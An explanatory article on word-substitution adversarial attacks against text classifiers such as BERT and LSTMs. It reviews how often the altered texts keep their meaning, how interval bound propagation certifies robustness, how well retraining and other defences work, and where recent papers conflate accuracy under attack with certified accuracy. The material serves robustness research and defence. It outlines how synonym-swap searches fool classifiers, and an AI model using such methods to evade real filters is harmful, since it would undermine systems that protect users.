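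In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that four common ways of generating substitutes all produce a large share of words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, and that the constraints meant to catch such words are "highly insufficient". Their list of counter-fitted neighbours for "on" includes "dates", "days" and the foreign prepositions "pour", "sur" and "sobre". The 2018 attack skips common prepositions, but the example shows how loosely the embedding can connect words.

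The attacks also introduce grammatical errors. When Morris and colleagues checked the texts with LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, 32% of the genetic attack's texts and 50% of TextFooler's had more errors than the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "we can appreciative it anyway".

Substitutes from a language model can also change a text's meaning, because an antonym often fits the context as well as a synonym. BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use such substitutes, had the lowest validity in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, at 55.4% each. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a beam search that also used them and could delete words. When people checked a sample of its outputs, only 7% preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these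 texts came from attacks on a model trained to resist attacks, which may have forced more drastic changes. GAversary carries a similar risk, but Singh and colleagues didn't test its texts on human readers.

### Why inference is more exposed than sentiment

In SNLI, the correct label depends on whether the details of the hypothesis match those of the premise. Suppose the premise is "A dog runs on the beach" and the hypothesis is "A dog is outside", which follows from it. If "dog" in the hypothesis becomes "animal", the hypothesis still follows. If it becomes "poodle", the correct label changes to neutral, because the dog may be another breed. If it becomes "cat", the correct label may be contradiction. In a film review, none of these swaps would change the correct sentiment label.

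A near-synonym therefore isn't close enough if it is narrower than the original word. Sememes worsen the problem by grouping different members of the same category, such as pie and popcorn. The hypothesis is also a single short sentence, so no other text makes up for the lost detail.

An example published by Maheshwary and colleagues clearly shows a substitution changing the correct label. The premise is that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the hypothesis is "If we travel for 90 minutes, we could arrive at larger ski resorts". Their attack changed "ski" to "skating" in the hypothesis, and BERT's answer changed from entailment to neutral. Neutral is correct for the altered text because the premise doesn't mention skating resorts, but the change still counted as a successful attack.

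This kind of false success is easiest in an untargeted attack, where any loss of detail that turns entailment into neutral is enough, but it can also happen in a targeted attack. In an example from Zang and colleagues, the premise describes two boys watching while a photographer takes pictures of a bride and groom. The genetic attack changed "Two boys look on" in the hypothesis to "Two man stare on", and the victim model's prediction switched from entailment to contradiction. If a reader takes "man" to mean "men", the hypothesis no longer follows from the premise.

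In another example from Zang and colleagues, the premise has a woman holding a dog on a leash, and the hypothesis has a man holding the leash. They report that the model predicted entailment at first and contradiction after the attack replaced "dog" with "canine". But contradiction looks like the correct label for both versions. They attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly, so they may have swapped the two predictions when they printed the example.

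Maheshwary and colleagues' 92% is the only human measurement of validity on inference among these studies. Alzantot, Zang, Dyrmishi, Mozes, Guo and their respective colleagues rated only sentiment texts. So we don't know how many of the successful SNLI attacks by the 2018 genetic algorithm or the particle swarm exposed real errors. The swap of "runner" for "racer" probably did, since someone who strives for a finish line is usually in a race. The published failures suggest that many other attacks did not.

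### The price of a higher success rate

An attacker can almost always raise the success rate by accepting worse substitutes, as Zang and colleagues did when they loosened the genetic attack's limits. Multiplying an attack's success rate by its validity gives a rough estimate of how many texts have an adversarial version that readers would still label correctly. These are the results on SST-2, in per cent:

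| Attack | BiLSTM: success | BiLSTM: validity | BiLSTM: product | BERT: success | BERT: validity | BERT: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, original limits | 67.7 | 65.5 | 44 | 66.2 | 74.5 | 49 |
| Genetic, loosened limits | 90.3 | 59.5 | 54 | 83.5 | 56.5 | 47 |
| WordNet, greedy | 73.3 | 72.0 | 53 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 43 |
| Sememes, swarm | 93.8 | 70.5 | 66 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 66 |

Against BERT, the looser limits raised the success rate by 17 points but produced no more valid texts. The validity of 56.5% is barely above the 50% that readers would reach by guessing between two labels. Against the BiLSTM, the looser limits produced more valid texts, and the six-point fall in validity could be due to chance.

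The swarm attack produced the most valid texts because it succeeded more often than the other attacks and its validity was about the same. This supports Zang and colleagues' claim that sememes offer a better balance than a looser embedding, at least for sentiment. The lower validity that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured would reduce the swarm's lead.

The search itself also tends to pick out invalid texts. Changing a text's sentiment is one of the surest ways to change a good classifier's answer, so an algorithm that ranks texts only by that answer will favour substitutions that change the sentiment. Consistent with this, Mozes and colleagues found that 98% of the genetic attack's failed texts kept their sentiment, compared with 86% of its successful ones. Heavier editing can't explain the difference, because among texts that kept their sentiment, the failed ones had 14.0% of their words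 changed and the successful ones 6.9%. Part of the difference may come from the original reviews, since a lukewarm review is easier for both people and models to misread.

People have the same difficulty fooling a classifier without changing a text's sentiment. Mozes and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to fool RoBERTa by changing single words while preserving the meaning and grammar. The crowdworkers fooled the model on 49% of the reviews, but only 58% of their successful texts kept the original sentiment.

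Morris and colleagues tested attacks under strict limits, which they set by asking people which changes preserved meaning. A substitute had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, the sentence vectors of the original and altered texts had to have a similarity of at least 0.98, and LanguageTool had to find no new errors. They applied these limits to TextFooler, then repeated the test with the search from the 2018 genetic attack. The target model was BERT on the MR dataset.

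| Search | Success, TextFooler's limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 91.1% | 10.6% | 4.06 |
| Genetic | 95.0% | 12.0% | 4.11 |

TextFooler accepts a word similarity of only 0.5, well below the 2018 attack's minimum, so tightening the 2018 attack's limits would probably reduce its success rate less. The word limit caused most of the fall, since few words have neighbours similar enough to meet it. Without it, the greedy version succeeded on 52.9% of texts, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar check.

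Some of the remaining altered texts clearly keep their meaning and correct label. Under the strict limits, the greedy attack changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive.

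## What do these attacks show about a model's robustness?

A successful attack proves that the victim model misclassifies at least one text that the attack's rules allow, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such text exists. Perturb alone failed on 48% of the IMDB reviews that Alzantot and colleagues attacked, while the full genetic attack failed on only 3%, so most of the reviews that survived Perturb did have an adversarial version.

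A failed search is conclusive only if it has tested every allowed version of the text. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that testing every version takes polynomial time if the number of changed words is fixed, but is practical only when that number is very small. A 100-word review with eight substitutes per word has about 318,000 versions with one or two changes, and 16 billion with up to four.

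### Upper and lower bounds

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which it answers correctly on every allowed version. Accuracy under attack, the share that it still gets right after an attack, is an upper bound on this, because some of the surviving texts may have adversarial versions that the search missed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because the method may fail to find a proof for a text on which the model is in fact robust:

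certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with typing errors in the sentence "you 've seen them a million times". An attacker who may replace up to three characters with their neighbours on the keyboard can produce 2,951 altered versions. Testing them all determines whether the model is robust to these changes on this sentence. A heuristic attack tests fewer and can miss a version that the model misclassifies. The paper's proof method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but it can fail to certify a sentence that is safe.

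Yang and colleagues call the largest number of word substitutions a model can withstand on a given text the maximum safe radius. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this radius, and a proof gives a lower bound. For example, an adversarial text with four changed words shows that the radius is at most three, and a proof that the model withstands every pair of substitutions shows that it is at least two.

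All these bounds depend on the list of substitutes. If the list lets "skirt" replace "dress", a model counts as robust only if it ignores a difference that sometimes matters. Accuracy under attack can therefore understate a model's robustness to substitutions that preserve meaning, even though it overstates robustness to all the substitutions the list allows. Hauser and colleagues stress the first error and conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests.

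### How interval bound propagation works

Jia et al. and Huang et al. both obtained their proofs in 2019 with interval bound propagation. This method calculates a range for every number inside the network that contains the number's value for all the altered texts, without running the network on each one.

1. For each word position, it takes the vectors of the original word and all its substitutes, and records the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
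2. For a weighted sum in the next layer, it finds the largest possible result by taking the top of the range for every input with a positive weight and the bottom for every input with a negative weight. Swapping these choices gives the smallest result.
3. An activation function such as ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method simply applies it to both ends of the range.
4. At the output, it compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each other class. If the correct class still wins, no allowed combination of substitutions can change the prediction.

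Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and for the softmax function, which LSTMs and attention layers need.

An invented example shows why the ranges can be too wide. Suppose the vectors are (1, 3) for "dull", (2, 2) for "dreary" and (1.5, 3.5) for "boring". The box runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 2 to 3.5 in the second. If the next layer computes 2x₁ − x₂, the three words give −1, 2 and −0.5, but the method gives a range from −1.5 to 2. The lower end comes from (1, 3.5), which combines the first coordinate of "dull" with the second coordinate of "boring" and isn't the vector of any of the words. Such errors add up from layer to layer and can make the ranges too wide to prove anything.

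Jia and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to keep its ranges narrow. They minimised

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets how much weight robustness gets. Training began with boxes shrunk almost to a point and slowly enlarged them. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered the CNN's certified accuracy by five percentage points. The model also learned to transform its word vectors so that boxes would fit around groups of synonyms more tightly. Without this step, or with the boxes drawn before the transformation instead of after it, no CNN got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set.

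Their boxes allow every word of the text to change at once. Huang et al. wanted a proof for at most δ changes, which needs a smaller region. They took each text with a single substitution and moved it δ times as far from the original. A text with δ substitutions is the average of δ of these points, so it lies in the region enclosed by all these points and the original.

### What the bounds show about trained models

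Jia and colleagues compared ordinary training with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training text, and certified training, which minimised the worst-case bound. They ran the genetic attack with a population of 60 texts for 40 generations, using their own fixed lists of substitutes. The IMDB model in this table is a CNN, and the SNLI model adds up the word vectors of each sentence. All figures are percentages.

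| Task | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB | Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDB | Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| SNLI | Data augmentation | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| SNLI | Certified | 75.0 | 72.7 |

For the CNN with certified training, only 8 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews are undecided, so its robust accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the CNN with data augmentation, robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. The low certified figure of 0.3% doesn't prove that this model is weak, because the ranges are usually very wide in a network that wasn't trained to narrow them.

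The narrow gap also means that the genetic attack can have missed the certified CNN's errors on at most eight reviews. But this model was probably easy to search. When the attack succeeded against it, a couple of substitutions were usually enough, whereas the other models' errors often took many. The certified CNN had also been unsure about most of these reviews before the attack. It had given the correct class more than 70% confidence in only 14% of the successful attacks, compared with 92% for the ordinary model and 87% for the one with data augmentation. The attack's low number of misses on this CNN therefore doesn't show that it would miss as few errors on a model that takes many substitutions to fool.

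Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. Most of the extra time that certification requires is spent during training, when each pass through the data takes two to four times as long as usual.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered texts, which fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The certified CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the many substitutions may act as noise, and that tighter bounds or better optimisation might recover some of the loss. Bad substitutes could also contribute to it. The 2018 attack once replaced "worst" with "biggest", and a model trained to ignore such changes loses a useful clue about the reviewer's opinion.

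### Why not treat synonyms as one word?

A simpler defence would give every group of synonyms a single shared vector. Swapping words within a group would then leave the model's input unchanged, so no search could exploit such swaps.

Jia and colleagues considered giving neighbouring words the same vector, but this is unworkable because chains of neighbours link "good" to "bad". All 19,122 words that these chains connect would share one vector, so a sentiment model could no longer distinguish praise from criticism. Of the remaining 30,878 words, 24,389 have no neighbours, so the change would not affect them.

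The defender can cut the chain somewhere between "good" and "bad", but each cut separates two words that the attacker may still swap. Wang, Jin and He proposed a defence of this kind, the Synonym Encoding Method, which gives many but not all neighbouring words the same code. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) list the accuracy of a CNN with this defence as 63.5% on IMDB under the genetic attack, compared with 2.6% for an undefended CNN and 76.0% for one given certified training with interval bounds. Partial merging clearly helps, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by only about two points, but it protects the model less than certified training does.

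### Retraining on adversarial texts

Another common defence is to add adversarial texts with their correct labels to the training data. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 of them from IMDB training reviews, added them to the 25,000 originals and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all the adversarial texts in its training data correctly, but it was no harder to attack on the test set. It had apparently learned those particular texts rather than a general resistance to substitutions.

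Zang and colleagues got a small improvement. They added 692 adversarial texts, 10% of the SST-2 training set, and retrained a BiLSTM. They did this once with unselected outputs of their swarm attack and once with the same number of outputs that they had checked by hand for a correct label. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Before | After adding unselected texts | After adding valid texts |
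|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | 67.7 | 64.2 | 62.6 |
| WordNet, greedy | 73.3 | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| Sememes, swarm | 93.8 | 90.9 | 89.5 |

Even the most successful retraining left the swarm attack working on almost nine sentences in ten.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi used more data, attacking 10% of the training texts of IMDB and SNLI and retraining BERT on the altered texts. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy under their hard-label attack by about 15 percentage points, and the attack had to change more words. But before retraining, BERT classified only 1.1% of the attacked IMDB reviews and 5.2% of the attacked SNLI pairs correctly, so the attack still worked on most texts afterwards.

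These weak results have several possible causes. Invalid adversarial texts teach the model wrong labels, but this explains only a small part of the weakness. In Zang and colleagues' experiment, selecting valid texts while keeping the number of texts fixed improved the result by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

A shortage of examples matters more, but adding examples only partly helps. Jia and colleagues trained on up to 64 random variants of each text but did not come close to the robustness of certified training. The size of the search space explains much of this. On SNLI, where the hypotheses are short, using four variants per text raised accuracy under attack by about four fifths of the difference between ordinary and certified training. On IMDB, where a typical review has 10³¹ allowed versions, it made up about two fifths of the difference.

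When the adversarial texts are generated probably also matters. Alzantot, Zang and Maheshwary generated theirs by attacking the old model, and then attacked a new one, which may have different weak points. In image classification, defenders usually generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Genetic search is too slow for that, but later defences use faster attacks with access to the model's gradients. One such defence, ASCC, looks for the worst point in the region enclosed by the vectors of a word and its synonyms. In Bouri and Saoud's table, a CNN trained with ASCC kept 75.5% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack, about the same as one trained with interval bounds, and scored higher on unaltered reviews (84.8% compared with 81.7%).

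Hauser and colleagues also found that BERT resisted many attacks after training on data that resembled those attacks. Adding a processing step after training reduced the attacks' success rates to below 5%. Failed attacks don't guarantee robustness, however, because an attacker who knew about the defence might search differently.

### Do adversarial texts fool other models?

If the attacks exposed a misunderstanding of language that models share, a text that fools one model should often fool another. Zang and colleagues tested this by giving BERT the texts that had fooled a BiLSTM, and giving the BiLSTM the texts that had fooled BERT. The table shows the percentage of these texts that the second model got wrong.

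| Attack | BiLSTM to BERT: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI | BERT to BiLSTM: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | 18 | 29 | 39 | 13 | 34 | 50 |
| WordNet, greedy | 23 | 35 | 35 | 18 | 41 | 55 |
| Sememes, swarm | 24 | 35 | 40 | 22 | 42 | 53 |

About four in five adversarial IMDB reviews fail against the second model, so most of them exploit weaknesses specific to the first. Maheshwary and colleagues found similar results with their hard-label attack. A bidirectional LSTM misclassified 13% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, and BERT misclassified 19% of those that had fooled the LSTM.

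Even these figures overstate how well the attacks transfer. The experimenters chose texts that the first model had classified correctly, but the second model may have misclassified some of them before any word changed. For example, BERT misclassifies about 9% of unaltered IMDB reviews, and the BiLSTM about 16% of SST-2 sentences.

Invalid texts also inflate the transfer rates. When a substitution changes the correct label and the second model rightly changes its answer, the experiment still counts a success. Zang and colleagues' judges disagreed with the original label of about 30% of the swarm's SST-2 texts, which could account for a large part of the 35% and 42% in the table. Transfer is highest on SNLI, where a near-synonym can most easily change the correct answer. A high transfer rate may therefore partly reflect bad substitutes, and the experiment would be worth repeating with texts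 that people have checked.

### Transformers and recent defences

Most certified results so far concern small networks. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) note in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* that interval bounds can loosen exponentially with depth, which makes them a poor fit for transformers. Their method, CISS, uses interval bounds only in a shallow initial encoder, which turns the text into a vector and limits how far any allowed substitution can move it. The rest of the network, which can be deep, classifies many copies of the vector, each with different random noise, and CISS returns the most common answer.

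If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most likely classes have probabilities p and q, the prediction can't change unless the vector moves further than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is 1.28. The text is certified if no substitution can move the vector that far. Zhao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB, 7.2 points above the next best method. The proof applies to the classifier with noise, and since it estimates p and q from random samples, it holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

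Bouri and Saoud's defence works with growth bounds instead. For each input coordinate j and output i, they calculate a number Mᵢⱼ that the slope of the output never exceeds. A change of δⱼ in each coordinate can then move the output by at most

Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|,

summed over j. Adding all the Mᵢⱼ to the training loss makes the model less sensitive to small changes. This took 25 seconds per pass through the IMDB training data for a BiLSTM, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

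They also tested BERT with TextFooler, the greedy attack, on 500 IMDB reviews. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Defence for BERT | Unaltered texts | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| SAFER | 93.5 | 9.5 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| Text-CRS | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| Growth bounds | 92.1 | 90.6 |

The last row comes from a single greedy attack, so it is limited evidence that BERT can lose almost all its weakness to word substitutions without losing ordinary accuracy. Testing it with the swarm or beam search would be useful. The formulas for the growth bounds cover LSTMs, CNNs and a type of network called S4, but not the layers of a transformer. For BERT, they can limit the effect of a change in its output vectors, but not how far a substitution moves those vectors. The defence was much less effective for S4, where accuracy on IMDB was 42.6% under the swarm attack.

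SAFER is a certified defence, yet BERT did no better with it than without it. One likely reason is that a certificate covers only the substitutes on the defender's list, and TextFooler can use others. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's list. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences for BERT, avoids this assumption by drawing the attacker's synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defender's from ordinary GloVe vectors.

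### The attacks as tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the genetic and swarm attacks to evaluate defences. Bouri and Saoud (2025) ran both, as did Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) in *S-GBT*, which extends growth bounds to the curvature of the output as well as its slope. Both papers, however, describe accuracy under attack as certified accuracy.

The 2025 paper reports 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB for growth bounds, but that figure is the BiLSTM's accuracy under the swarm attack. The same model scored 77.8% under the genetic attack, so 84.3% can't be a guarantee against the genetic attack's substitutes. The swarm attack gave the highest of several upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, and the lowest is the informative one.

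The 2026 paper reports 90.7% certified accuracy for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, again measured under the swarm attack. This figure includes only questions the model classified correctly before the attack, which were just 63.3% of the total. The model would therefore classify about 57% of all questions correctly under attack.

The paper compares these figures with results copied from the 2025 table. The older results seem to count all texts, since accuracy under attack is below ordinary accuracy in every row. Multiplying the new figures by the accuracy on unaltered texts puts both on the same basis. This table does so for the genetic attack, in per cent:

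| Dataset and model | Growth bounds (2025) | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 76.6 | 83.0 | 65.9 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 77.8 | 85.6 | 75.7 |
| Yahoo!, CNN | 66.1 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
| Yahoo!, BiLSTM | 67.0 | 87.5 | 58.1 |

S-GBT now does worse than the 2025 method in all four rows, and the same is true for the other two attacks that Bouri and colleagues ran. Their reported gains of up to 23.4 points appear to come from the change in how they counted.

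### Rare errors and typical behaviour

An attack looks for the worst allowed text, so its success rate may be a poor measure of how the model handles ordinary variation in wording. Yang and colleagues' attack fooled BERT on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews, changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for over 90% of reviews, BERT correctly classified more than 90% of that review's randomly altered versions.

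They estimated the second figure by sampling. To know the share of correct answers to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to test

N > ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

random versions. For an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 texts, however large the search space is.

These results are compatible because even a small share of an enormous number of possible texts is a large number. If one version in a million fools the model, a review with 10³¹ versions has 10²⁵ adversarial ones. Resistance to random changes also offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If the model is right on 90% of random versions, an attacker who submits 50 of them has a 99.5% chance of finding an error. A spam filter should be judged by its worst case, because spammers can test their emails. Accuracy on random versions is a better guide for a company that sorts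 customer reviews nobody has tampered with.

Genetic search can also generate typical variations instead of the worst ones. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, use it to estimate how uncertain a large language model is about its answer to a question. They ask the model many altered versions of the question and measure how closely the similarities between the answers match those between the questions.

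Song and colleagues' search starts by replacing a keyword with a synonym or a broader or narrower term, or by deleting it. It favours versions close to the original question, cuts them into pieces, joins the pieces into new sentences and then changes more keywords. It doesn't use the language model's answers to select versions. They sample from several generations because the later ones have usually drifted further from the original question.

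Song and colleagues judged the uncertainty scores by how well they separated wrong answers from correct ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and a version of Llama 3.1, the genetic variations gave better scores than paraphrases written by ChatGPT on all three datasets compared. Some variations change the question, so a different answer may be correct. They therefore gave more weight to versions that resemble many of the others in both question and answer.
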